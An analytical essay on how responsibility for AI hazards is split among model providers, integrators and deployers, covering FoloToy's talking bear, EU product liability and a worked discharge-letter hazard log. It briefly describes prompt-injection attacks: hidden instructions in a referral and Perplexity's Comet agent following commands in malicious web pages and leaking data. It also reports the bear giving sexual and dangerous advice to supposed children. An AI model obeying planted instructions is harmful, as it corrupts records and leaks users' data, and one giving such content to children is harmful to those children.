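OpenAI used to review applications before launch. According to the changelog in its usage policies, it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022 and stopped requiring them to register their applications a month later. Since then it has relied on automated and manual monitoring. It still requires prior approval for work in national security or law enforcement, and for services that give third parties direct access to its models.

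For a March 2026 report, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested how much providers ask of new developers. Landymore reported in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot imitating a talking teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

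Providers monitor traffic after customers sign up. OpenAI runs classifiers, which are programs that flag prohibited content, and Anthropic has a team that can warn customers, slow their access or cut them off. Anthropic's customers must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information about how they use the model.

Monitoring can find text that breaks a rule, such as sexual content, but it is far less useful for checking conditions that the integrator has to meet outside the model. The provider can see the draft discharge letter but not whether a doctor read it, and it can't easily tell that the person asking about matches is five years old. Neither company's usage policy gives figures for how often the company checks that integrators have met their conditions, or how many it has suspended for failing to. A total of banned accounts wouldn't give the number of these suspensions, because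 it would also include spammers and fraudsters.

### FoloToy's bear

FoloToy, a company in Singapore, sold Kumma, a plush bear with a microphone and speaker that talked to children through a language model. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but owners could choose another model on a website.

In November 2025 PIRG published its fortieth toy safety report, which its New York affiliate summarised in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (NYPIRG, 2025). Testers talked to four AI toys, and Kumma did worst. With GPT-4o, it gave advice about kissing, explained sexual fetishes in detail and asked the supposed child what would be fun to explore. Fox News reported that with a model from the French provider Mistral, it explained where to find knives, pills and matches and how to light a match. Some of the sexual conversations lasted more than ten minutes, according to Combs (2025).

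OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the report and didn't disclose the terms, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI cited its ban on exploiting, endangering or sexualising minors, and said in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* that it monitors and enforces its rules for all developers. FoloToy first promised to withdraw only its Kumma teddy bear. It then stopped selling all its products and announced a company-wide safety audit, Futurism reported.

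The audit took a week. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore found that FoloToy was selling the bears again and that its website offered OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models, and he inferred that OpenAI had restored access. When PIRG asked in 2026, OpenAI said that access was still revoked, while FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1. PIRG noted that FoloToy's claim might be false, and Landymore thought it more than possible that FoloToy had opened a new account under another name. Nobody outside the two companies can settle this, and parents have no way to check which model a bear uses.

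OpenAI knew that its own chatbot was unsuitable for young children, since it bars users under 13. It may not have known that it was supplying FoloToy's bear, because it had not required developers to register their applications for three years. When Ars Technica asked about a different toymaker, Alilo, OpenAI had to investigate whether the company was using its models at all. FoloToy was in the best position to take responsibility for the hazard, because it knew that its customers were children and which models it was offering them. After the audit, it said it had "strengthened and upgraded" its safeguards, so it presumably had some before, but they didn't stop testers who simply kept asking.

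OpenAI's policy covered this hazard better than most. The current version bans exposing minors to sexual or violent content, but a ban on an outcome doesn't give a toymaker a test to pass. A proper entry in FoloToy's log might have required ten-minute conversations with persistent questions, on every model the website offered, before the first sale. PIRG found the problem from outside with roughly this kind of test.

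Suspension was also a poor control for the whole product, because OpenAI could stop supplying GPT-4o but had no power over the answers from Mistral's model. Public pressure seems to have done more, since PIRG retested the bear and found it had improved, according to Ars Technica. The testers were adults, so the tests don't measure how many children heard anything similar.

OpenAI still lets toymakers use its models, but it holds them responsible for keeping minors safe and requires them to obtain parental consent and follow child privacy law. PIRG's March report identified more than 20 toys running on OpenAI's models, according to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use them. Also in March, two US senators asked the Federal Trade Commission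 to investigate toy companies' marketing (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children*, 2026). Their request was about Mattel and other toy companies, so it largely did not address how model providers check developers.

### Injured people and the EU's new product law

Governments could leave cases like this to tort law, the law on compensating people for harm. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) that clarifying how tort law applies to companies that modify foundation models would keep new regulation narrow, but may not be enough to control the risks. The threat of a lawsuit also gives a downstream company little incentive to fix a risk in the model that it can't see.

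The EU has made its rules much clearer with Directive 2024/2853, the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. Damage includes death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so a child merely upset by a toy would probably have no claim. The bears that FoloToy sold in 2025 fall under the older rules.

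The manufacturer of the finished product is liable, and so is the manufacturer of a defective component that made the product defective. A digital service counts as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. A hosted model in a letter-drafting application seems to qualify, although courts have not yet had a chance to rule on this.

Suppose an Irish hospital uses a version of the application launched in 2027, and a patient reacts severely to penicillin after a letter omits the allergy. If the application cut off the last pages of the record before sending it to the model, the provider has a defence, because the defect comes from the design of the finished product. If the model received the whole record and dropped the allergy, the patient can also try to claim against the provider. The provider would probably reply that nobody should expect perfect summaries from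 a language model, and that it warned its customers to check them.

A usage policy that bans toys would support a provider's argument that it could not have foreseen use by children, but it would not decide the case. Courts have to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product as well as how its maker intended them to use it. The provider would struggle to make that argument if several toymakers openly advertised that their toys use its model.

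The directive also lets courts obtain the figures that integrators can't. If the patient makes a plausible case, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A provider could therefore have to disclose its internal tests of omissions in a lawsuit, after years in which the Act's documentation rules hadn't clearly required it to share them.

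### Why the contract doesn't bind the patient

The patient never agreed to the terms between the software company and the model provider. Article 15 of the directive also stops companies from using any contract to limit or exclude their liability to the injured person, so a disclaimer in the hospital's own paperwork wouldn't protect them either.

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the full amount from any one of them. If the court awards €500,000 against both the software company and the provider, the patient may collect all of it from the provider, which is more likely to have the money. The provider can then use the indemnity in their contract to demand the €500,000 from the software company, subject to national law. If the software company is bankrupt, the provider bears the loss.

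If the patient collects from the software company instead, that company can try to recover some of the money from the provider, but only up to the limit of twelve months' fees. The contract changes how much each company ends up paying, but not the patient's claim.

This gives the provider a reason to care about the integrator's controls even with a strong indemnity, because a small company may not have the money to honor it. Insurance would help both companies.

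### Google as a component supplier

An American court has considered a similar question about Google. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued its maker, Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The founders had worked on language models at Google before starting the company, and Google later rehired them and paid to license the company's technology. Google said it hadn't designed or managed the app.

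In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She treated the app as a product, at least for claims about its design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker, because Garcia had alleged enough about Google's involvement. In American law, a component supplier can be liable if its part is defective, or if it substantially participated in integrating the part into a product and the integration made the product defective.

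A judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the judge didn't find that Google had done anything wrong. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, on undisclosed terms, before a jury or appeal court could examine the question. The case is also atypical, since few model providers have such close ties to the companies that build on their models.

The test of substantial participation could still discourage providers from helping with handovers. A provider that helps the software company design its safeguards for long records is participating in the integration, and might take on more liability than one that only sells access. A lawyer might therefore advise the provider against giving the help that the integrator needs. A provider that keeps its distance can still be liable for a defect in the model itself, but it has less of its own conduct to defend in court.

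### Two American proposals

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would move liability in opposite directions. Both will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends in January 2027.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. Deployers could be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The bill would also restrict contracts that unreasonably limit a developer's liability to deployers, so it might apply to the twelve-month liability caps in developers' current terms.

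Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits over errors when professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use AI to serve their clients. In return, developers would have to publish a model card and the specification that governs the model's behaviour. This would come close to a legal transfer of responsibility from developers to professionals. But a model card could meet the requirement without stating how often the model omits information, and a doctor who signed a letter with an omission would still face the patient's claim.

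Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that another company in the supply chain was at fault.

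## Rules for assigning a hazard, with a worked example

Contracts and liability law mostly settle who pays after a letter has harmed a patient, so before the first letter goes out, the software company and the hospital still have to agree who will be responsible for each hazard. Legal scholars and safety researchers have proposed several rules, but different rules often assign the same hazard to different companies.

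### Control, foresight, cost and benefit

The most natural rule is to assign a hazard to whoever controls its cause. Teichmann compares this to product safety law, in which manufacturers have the main duties because they control the design. Model providers control the training data and the built-in safeguards, while deployers control who uses an application, for what, and with which human checks. The rule is clear when one company controls the whole cause. But in the omitted allergy case, the provider trained a model that loses details, the software company chose to pass the allergy list through it, and the hospital decided how many minutes a doctor gets for each letter. Any of them could have prevented the omission, so the rule assigns the hazard to all three.

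Another rule assigns a hazard to whoever can foresee it. A provider can foresee that its language model will sometimes produce disinformation. A hospital, in one of Teichmann's examples, can foresee that doctors will trust a diagnostic tool too much, and can train them not to. But a company that doesn't look for hazards won't foresee many. The AI Act partly deals with this by requiring makers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, so they can't use not having thought of it as an excuse.

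Developers seem to foresee some hazards better than others. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of developers who build AI agents, found that they noticed risks close to their product, such as inaccurate output and errors that build up over several steps, but were less alert to risks further downstream. They ranked risks largely by harm to the business, such as slower adoption or failures in live use, so a wrong letter that nobody complains about would rank low.

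Economists and lawyers often prefer to assign a risk to the party that can reduce it most cheaply, whom the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider. Gardhouse and colleagues reason this way when they argue that the provider should stop a model from reproducing sensitive training data. Suppose a provider could halve omissions for every customer by spending $200,000 on further training, and each integrator could do the same for itself by spending $5,000 on checks. The provider's fix is cheaper if more than 40 integrators need it. That many companies may well need a model that omits fewer details, but hardly any need one that can interpret a particular hospital's abbreviations, so the integrator should handle those. In practice, nobody knows all these costs. The provider also has little reason to spend $200,000 to save its customers money unless they pay for it or the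 law requires it.

The last of these rules puts responsibility on whoever benefits. Teichmann likens it to making polluters pay, and suggests that a bank saving money through automated credit scoring should spend some of the saving on compliance. The rule is a reasonable way to decide who should pay for safety work but a poor way to decide who should do it, because all three parties benefit from every discharge letter. Each letter earns the provider a fee, supports the software company's subscription and saves the hospital a doctor's time.

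Teichmann also counts capability, meaning expertise, money and technical access. When it is unclear who should fix a problem in a model, he suggests asking who controls that part of the model and who can repair it. That works if the same company does both. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The organisation that uses the AI would keep primary responsibility, although it may not know about a risk that a supplier built in, and sometimes the supplier doesn't know either. In a hazard log, that organisation would own the hazard, and its suppliers would have to give it controls and information.

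### The Berkeley profile

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, offers a more practical rule. (Anthony Barrett is not the Stephen Barrett who led the review of DeepMind's safety case.) The profile is voluntary guidance, mainly for the developers of the largest models, and builds on the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency.

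Under the profile's rule, a company should take on a risk task if its information, capability or opportunity to develop the capability is enough for constructive action, or substantially greater than that of others in the chain. Because opportunity counts, a provider can't avoid a task by never having hired anyone to do it. The rule also applies when a company "reasonably" believes it might have the means, so it has to check before declining.

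For model providers, the profile lists tests that need direct access to the model or its training data, such as tests of what the model doesn't know. Providers should also identify foreseeable uses and misuses, take precautions against the misuses, and give integrators and deployers the information they need to manage their own risks. Downstream companies should define the specific context of their application and manage the risks that come with it. They should use the provider's information and ask for more when they need it. If they find a serious flaw in the model that could affect other customers, they should report it to the provider, even if it caused only a near miss.

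Asking and answering are both tasks under this rule, so a provider that withholds relevant test results has not done its part. Two companies can also have the same task. For example, the provider and the software company should both test for omissions in long documents if each can do so usefully.

The Berkeley profile is less helpful on ownership because it assigns tasks rather than hazards. Two companies could each complete every task on their list without either deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The comparison with others in the chain is also hard to make from outside, because a software company can't tell whether a provider's information is substantially better than its own without knowing which tests the provider has run.

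### Safety in the model and safety in use

Behind these rules is a disagreement about where safety work does the most good. The best argument for concentrating on the model concerns deliberate misuse. Some outputs, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, are dangerous whichever application produces them, and an attacker needs only one application that will produce them. Suppose 500 integrators each have a 99% chance of building a good filter. If their chances are independent, the probability that all 500 succeed is

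$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.7\%$$

A provider that trains the model to refuse, and filters requests itself, protects all 500 applications at once, including the careless ones.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University makes the best case for the opposite view, that safety exists only in a context of use. Its example is Hurricane Katrina. After the levees failed in 2005, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system. But weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths, and better levees don't fix those problems. The essay concludes that each company can reduce the hazards in its own component without reducing the harm to people. It recommends starting from the harm and working back through everything that contributes to it, much as a fault tree does.

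The essay also questions whether a provider can rule out misuse by forbidding it. Car makers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, even if a contract prohibits it. Some long conversations with chatbots have also worn down the models' safety training, which a test of single answers would not reveal. The essay argues that deployers should assess the risks of their own uses but not systemic risks, and that companies should bring in outside experts because neither developers nor deployers have all the relevant knowledge.

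Each argument is strongest for a different kind of hazard, since a hospital can't do much about nerve agents and a model provider can't do much about a doctor who has two minutes per letter. The argument from context doesn't excuse the provider from measuring its model, because the software company needs to know how often the model loses details.

### What 272 experts thought

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should be responsible for 24 types of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, a survey repeated over several rounds, in which participants see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and can revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

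Participants rated seven kinds of actor on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). They rated only risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 to 163 per risk. The researchers counted a result as consensus if at least 90% of the ratings were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it.

Developers of general-purpose models received a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 on nearly all 24 risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Deployers had moderate to high ratings on many risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. One expert compared model developers to social media platforms, saying that individuals are responsible for the misinformation they share but the platform is the best place to intervene.

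Saeri and colleagues warn that responsibility shared among many actors can end up with none of them. They want model developers and governance bodies to keep primary responsibility, and other actors to add layers of protection.

The study is good evidence that people who work on AI risk expect a lot from model providers, but weaker evidence that providers should own particular hazards. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, but asked experts for a single rating. An expert could give a provider the same 5 for causing the risk or for having the money to fix it. The researchers describe the remaining disagreement about responsibility as "largely normative", so more data would not settle it. They also didn't ask which measures would work.

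The risk categories are also broad. One is "lack of capability or robustness", which would cover an omitted allergy and almost any other malfunction. None of the seven actors is called an integrator, and a software company that builds on someone else's model could count as a specialised developer or perhaps a deployer.

The sample has limits too. The experts volunteered, so they may be more worried about AI than their colleagues. Of those who gave a region, 79% were in Europe or North America, and only nine worked for frontier AI companies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. A bank is more likely to buy foundation models than to train them, so it would gain if providers took on more responsibility. The researchers say the bank did not influence the results.

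### Three options for regulators

If companies don't divide the work sensibly by themselves, governments can do it for them. Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with the risks that arise when a company modifies someone else's foundation model:

| Option | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate the companies that modify models | Regulators can act directly against a risky modification, and companies know their duties | The rules cover a very large number of companies, many of them small, which may lack the access to find the risks |
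| Require model providers to limit the risks of modification | The rules cover few companies and build on what many already do | Providers can't predict every modification and may ban useful ones to be safe |
| Add no new regulation, but clarify tort law or publish voluntary guidance | Regulation stays narrow, and guidance needs no new law | Companies may ignore the guidance, and injured people may struggle to prove a developer's carelessness |

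The first option would be difficult at the scale of Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which lets customers modify them. The service grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. A regulator that had to review a safety case from each would run out of qualified reviewers.

Williams and colleagues recommend combining the options in stages. Governments should publish voluntary guidance now for both providers and downstream companies. When governments regulate providers, they should require them to consider how customers might modify a model and to add safeguards where feasible. Governments should meanwhile track harm from modified models, and regulate downstream companies only if the guidance and the provider rules prove insufficient. The downstream rules would apply only to a company that modified a regulated model and either knowingly weakened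 its safeguards or had other reasons to think the risk might be unacceptable. That company would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable.

This sequence suits the dangers Williams and colleagues have in mind, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it is less useful for the discharge letters. Their definition of modification is broad enough to include the instructions and software that a company puts around a model, so the letter-drafting company could qualify as a modifier. But the company leaves the model's safeguards alone, so it would probably never have any duties under their scheme. The proposed guidance would help the company more. Under it, providers would identify versions clearly and supply or recommend ways to test modified models, and the company could cite an official document when asking for these.

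### Six hazards in a discharge-letter tool

Suppose the software company rents a hosted model and sells its letter-drafting tool to a hospital that sends 10,000 discharge letters a month. The tool reads the patient's record and any incoming documents, such as the family doctor's referral, and a hospital doctor checks and signs each draft. In England, DCB0129 and DCB0160 would require the software company and the hospital to each keep a hazard log. This table combines six invented entries from the two logs.

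| Hazard | Cause | Provider's information | Control | Owner | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented dose | The record names a drug without a dose, and the model fills the gap | General error rates; a rule that a professional must review medical advice | The application compares each dose with the prescribing system and flags any mismatch | Software company | An invented dose that happens to match an old prescription |
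| Omitted allergy | The model drops the allergy while condensing a long record | Maximum input size; at best a warning about long documents | The application copies the allergy list; the doctor compares letter and record | Hospital | Allergies that appear only in free-text notes and that the doctor misses |
| Hidden instructions in an incoming document | A referral contains text, invisible to staff, telling the model to change the letter | Success rates of attacks in the provider's own test setup | The application removes invisible text, and the model can't send letters or open other records | Software company | Instructions in visible text; new kinds of attack |
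| Another patient's data disclosed | The application attaches a page from the wrong record, or the model repeats its training data | Terms on storing customers' data and training on it | The application loads one record at a time and checks names and patient numbers | Software company | A stray diagnosis with no name or number attached |
| Silent model change | The provider updates the model without changing its name | Release notes, or a fixed version, if the provider offers them | The software company reruns the same test letters every week | Software company | Letters drafted between the change and the next test |
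| Reviewer over-reliance | Most drafts are right, so doctors stop comparing them with the record | A general warning to check outputs | Training, enough time for each letter, and a monthly audit | Hospital | Errors in letters outside the audit sample |

The owners in this table are a judgment, and applying the rules one at a time would have produced different ones:

| Hazard | Control | Foresight | Lowest cost |
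|---|---|---|---|
| Invented dose | Software company | Provider | Software company |
| Omitted allergy | Provider, software company and hospital | Hospital | Software company |
| Hidden instructions | Software company | Provider | Provider |
| Another patient's data | Software company, or the provider if the data came from training | The same | The same |
| Silent model change | Provider | Provider | Provider for giving notice; software company for testing letters |
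| Reviewer over-reliance | Hospital | Hospital | Software company |

The table omits the benefit rule because it gives nearly the same answer in every row, since all three companies gain from every letter. The rule is most useful for over-reliance. The hospital bought the tool to save doctors' time, including some they used to spend reading the record. Under this rule, the hospital should give back some of the saved time for checking.

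Over-reliance is also a hazard where the easiest control can belong to someone other than the natural owner. The hospital decides how much time doctors have and whether anyone audits their work. But the software company could redesign the screen once, for all its customers, so that a doctor can't sign a letter without seeing the allergies in the original record. The hospital should still own the hazard, because only it can see whether its doctors are checking the letters. The software company's log should list the screen design as a control that the hospital depends on.

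The provider can foresee hidden instructions more easily and guard against them at lower cost, because it sees attacks on many customers and can train its model to resist them. The software company is still the better owner of this hazard, because it decides what a successful attack can do. If the model can only write a draft, an attacker can at worst corrupt one letter, but if it can also search the hospital's records and send email, the same attack could leak hundreds of files. The provider doesn't know which of these tools the company has built.

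The leak of another patient's data is two hazards with different causes. Every rule assigns the leak to the software company if the application mixed up two records, and to the provider if the model repeated a passage from its training data. The company needs to keep the causes separate in its log, because its check on names and patient numbers may catch both kinds of leak, but fixing the record mix-up would not stop the model from repeating training data. The hospital may also be responsible, whoever caused the leak, since data protection law would usually make it answerable for how it handles patients' data.

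The provider completely controls a silent model change and could warn every customer with a single email, so under most of the rules it should own that hazard. The table lists the software company instead because an owner must have accepted the job. Under its standard terms, a provider promises little about how a new version will perform on one customer's letters. The software company could negotiate 30 days' notice of changes and record that as a control. Until then, listing the provider as owner would leave nobody watching the hazard.

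The provider therefore owns none of the six hazards, even though the Delphi experts gave model developers high ratings almost everywhere. Under the Berkeley profile, it would still have to test for the weaknesses that only it can examine and answer the software company's questions about them. All six hazards are in somebody's log, but no rule can assign a hazard that nobody has noticed.

### Twenty faulty letters a month

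The hospital can't decide whether to accept the omitted allergies without an estimate of how many there will be. As an illustration, suppose the model omits an allergy from 2% of letters and the doctors catch 90% of the omissions:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times (1 - 0.90) = 20$$

The model produces 200 faulty drafts a month. The doctors correct 180 of them, and the other 20 go out as faulty letters, which adds up to 240 a year. Most of these letters would probably do no harm.

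All three inputs are invented. The hospital can count its letters, but it can't get the 2% omission rate from a provider's benchmark. Annex XII of the AI Act doesn't require providers to report one, and the rates in system cards, such as Anthropic's rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, measure other things.

Even a very good medical benchmark would not give the provider the omission rate at this hospital. That rate depends on how long the hospital's records are, whether its nurses type allergies into the list or the notes, what instructions the software company gives the model, and whether the application cuts off the last pages. The provider doesn't know any of these, so it would have to choose arbitrary values for its test.

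So the integrator has to measure the rate on the whole application rather than the bare model, and say which letters the percentage is a share of. If one patient in five has a recorded allergy, only 2,000 of the 10,000 letters have an allergy to omit. The same 200 omissions are then 2% of all letters and 10% of the letters for patients with allergies. If a software company reports "2%" and the hospital reads it as a share of allergic patients, the company has understated the hazard fivefold.

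A test on 1,000 old records that found 20 omissions would give an estimated omission rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.1% (a 95% confidence interval). With doctors catching 90% of omissions, that means between 13 and 31 faulty letters a month. Before the test, someone has to read each record and find every allergy, which takes about 167 hours at ten minutes per record. The company only has to do this once for a given set of records, and can then rerun the test with little extra work when the model changes. The hospital has to provide the records, with the patients' privacy protected.

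The software company can't measure the 90% catch rate, because it depends on the hospital's doctors and their workload. The hospital could measure it by planting known omissions in some drafts and counting how many its doctors catch, with a safeguard to stop any planted error from leaving the hospital. If they caught 90 out of 100, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. With the 2% held fixed, that gives between 11 and 35 faulty letters a month, an even wider range than the software company's test gave. The estimate needs one number from each company, which is a good reason for the hospital to own this hazard, since it can get the omission rate from the software company but can't easily pass on its doctors' habits.

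The calculation can include further controls, but the doctors' 90% catch rate may not hold for the omissions that remain. Suppose the application copies the allergy list into each letter, and this prevents 160 of the 200 omissions. The other 40 involve allergies that appear only in the notes. If the doctors still caught 90% of these, four faulty letters a month would remain.

But the doctors may have been catching mostly the easy cases. They could reach their 90% by catching all 160 omissions from the list, where the allergy is obvious, and only 20 of the 40 from the notes. Copying the list would then prevent only errors that the doctors would have caught anyway, and 20 faulty letters a month would still go out. To check, the hospital should plant some omissions of allergies that appear only in the notes, and separately count how many of those the doctors catch.

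## Hazards that appear in neither party's register

The hospital can plant omissions in its draft letters because someone there already suspects that doctors will miss some. People don't test for hazards they don't suspect. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why a business may not know about a risk that its AI suppliers created. A supplier may know about the risk and keep quiet, most likely for commercial reasons. It may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from how two suppliers' products interact, and appear only once the business starts using the finished system.

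These reasons come from legal analysis, not from a survey of businesses, and they explain only why a company might not know about a hazard. A hazard can also go unclaimed when two companies both know about it but each relies on the other to control it. Some hazards become visible only across many products or after months of use. Companies rarely publish their hazard logs, so outsiders can seldom prove that an entry was missing. Most of the available evidence concerns hazards that surprised companies or that one company openly left to another.

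### Combining a model with tools and outside documents

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with an agent that carries out tasks by itself. In 2025 security researchers showed that the agent could follow commands in a malicious web page, and that a specially written web address could make it leak data from connected services. Neither a model that only reads text nor a browser that only opens pages can be misused this way. The hazard arises when one product reads strangers' text, acts on it and can reach the user's accounts.

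*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents the safety information available on Comet and 29 other widely used agents. Perplexity had published research on resisting such attacks, but the researchers found no safety evaluation of Comet itself.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses the term *cascade* for the way each component changes what the next one receives. In its hypothetical example, an employer offers its staff a mental health chatbot, and an employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The software looks up the employee's recent messages, which mention deadlines and late-night work. Another company's service checks for signs of a crisis and reports one. The employer's server adds a crisis plan, and an open-weight model writes a reply that treats the employee as a person in crisis. The employee's moment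 of stress has led to a formal report, although no single component broke down.

A test of the model alone would miss this, because the model responded sensibly to the crisis plan it received. Most model tests measure general abilities on standard tasks, or vary one component while holding the others fixed. A test of the finished chatbot might catch the false alarm, but only if a tester thought to send a mild complaint from an account with a history of late-night messages. Even then, the tester wouldn't know whether the database, the crisis detector or the plan had caused the error, and so wouldn't know which company to contact. Testing is even harder for agents, which may choose different tools each time they run.

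Neumann and Singh rely on a brief review of the literature and on invented cases, so they can't say how many failures both kinds of test miss. Their evidence also doesn't establish that unintended failures are "inevitable" in systems that no single company can observe as a whole. Their explanation of why the two kinds of test leave a gap is convincing without that claim.

### Knowing about a hazard and not passing it on

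For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. One of them built machine translation demos from existing parts and released them for others to use. He said that "there is always a risk that the translation can be biased", but he didn't consider it his job to fix. He had little reason to write a warning, because he expected the next engineer to know about bias already and placed the final responsibility on the client who would run the service.

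Others in the chain reasoned similarly. One engineer near its start compared his work to making a machine that makes pipe, which somebody else then turns into gun barrels. Near the end of the chain, a technical lead at a company that sold virtual reality software to defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". Widder and Nafus found that engineers consistently acknowledged possible harms but saw dealing with them as someone else's job, almost always outside their own team.

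They trace this partly to *modularity*, splitting software into parts so that an engineer can work on one without knowing the details of the others. Modularity saves a lot of time, but it also removes the everyday reasons to ask what happens in the other parts. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, lists it as one of four common barriers to responsible work on AI.

The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release and covered only 27 people, too few to represent an industry. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. Studies from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who had never considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work. Later studies describe specialist roles, routine tests, and internal databases where teams record users' complaints and model failures. Some companies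 now count good documentation towards employees' performance targets.

Ignorance is therefore a weaker explanation than it was in 2022. But Deng and colleagues also report that it is often unclear who must write the documentation, and that teams struggle to keep it current when models change quickly. An internal database helps the next company in the chain only if someone sends that company the relevant entries. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the evidence shows what practitioners say about their work better than what they do.

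### Leaving the control to the other company

HubSpot, which sells software for managing customers, has a product called Breeze that lets businesses build AI agents by filling in templates. HubSpot's system automatically selects a model from OpenAI. Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot's safety information concentrates on security and compliance certificates. HubSpot had also hired a firm to look for ways to break into the product, but did not publish the firm's methods or results. HubSpot leaves safeguards specific to each agent to the customer.

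By default, a Breeze agent needs a person's approval before it acts. But an agent that starts automatically, for example when a customer record changes, can run without approval. A business could list "human approval" and HubSpot's certificates as controls in its log, while HubSpot relies on the business to add safeguards. OpenAI expects its customers to arrange human review of high-stakes actions. Staufer and colleagues document this division of work but no accident resulting from it. If an accident did happen, the companies could blame one another. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which the customer blames the provider's model and the provider blames the customer's integration.

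Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of their 30 agents, as of the end of 2025:

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business agent platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

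Companies disclosed least about the business platforms, where customers must supply many of the safeguards themselves. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI (for AgentKit) generally offer optional safety modules and disclose little about built-in protection. For 25 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no results from the company's own safety tests. Only four agents had a system card covering the agent and not just the model inside it.

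Companies may tell their customers things in confidence that they do not publish, so these figures probably overstate how little business customers know. The Index also leaves out products for a single field, such as a letter-drafting tool for hospitals. But a buyer who relies on public documents often could not tell which safeguards exist and which the seller expects the buyer to build.

### Counting one safeguard twice

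A company can also overestimate its protection by counting one existing safeguard as two. Suppose a medication chatbot relies on the model's own refusals and on a filter that checks each answer, and each layer fails on 1% of dangerous requests. If the failures are independent, both layers fail on 1 in 10,000 of those requests.

But a common cause, such as a request in a language that neither layer handles well, can defeat both. Reliability engineers use the *beta factor*, written β, for the share of a layer's failures that come from a cause it has in common with the other layer. If each layer fails with probability *q*, common causes account for β*q* of that and separate causes for (1 − β)*q*. Both layers fail if a common cause occurs, or if two separate failures coincide:

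$$P \approx \beta q + \big[(1-\beta)q\big]^2$$

With a failure rate of 1% and a common cause behind 10% of failures, this gives

$$P \approx 0.1 \times 0.01 + (0.9 \times 0.01)^2 = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081$$

Both layers fail on about 11 dangerous requests in 10,000, not 1. The common cause accounts for more than nine in ten of these joint failures. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, states the general rule that even a small common cause can dominate when the separate failure rates are low. A third layer with the same weakness would only reduce the joint failures from 10.8 to 10.0 in 10,000.

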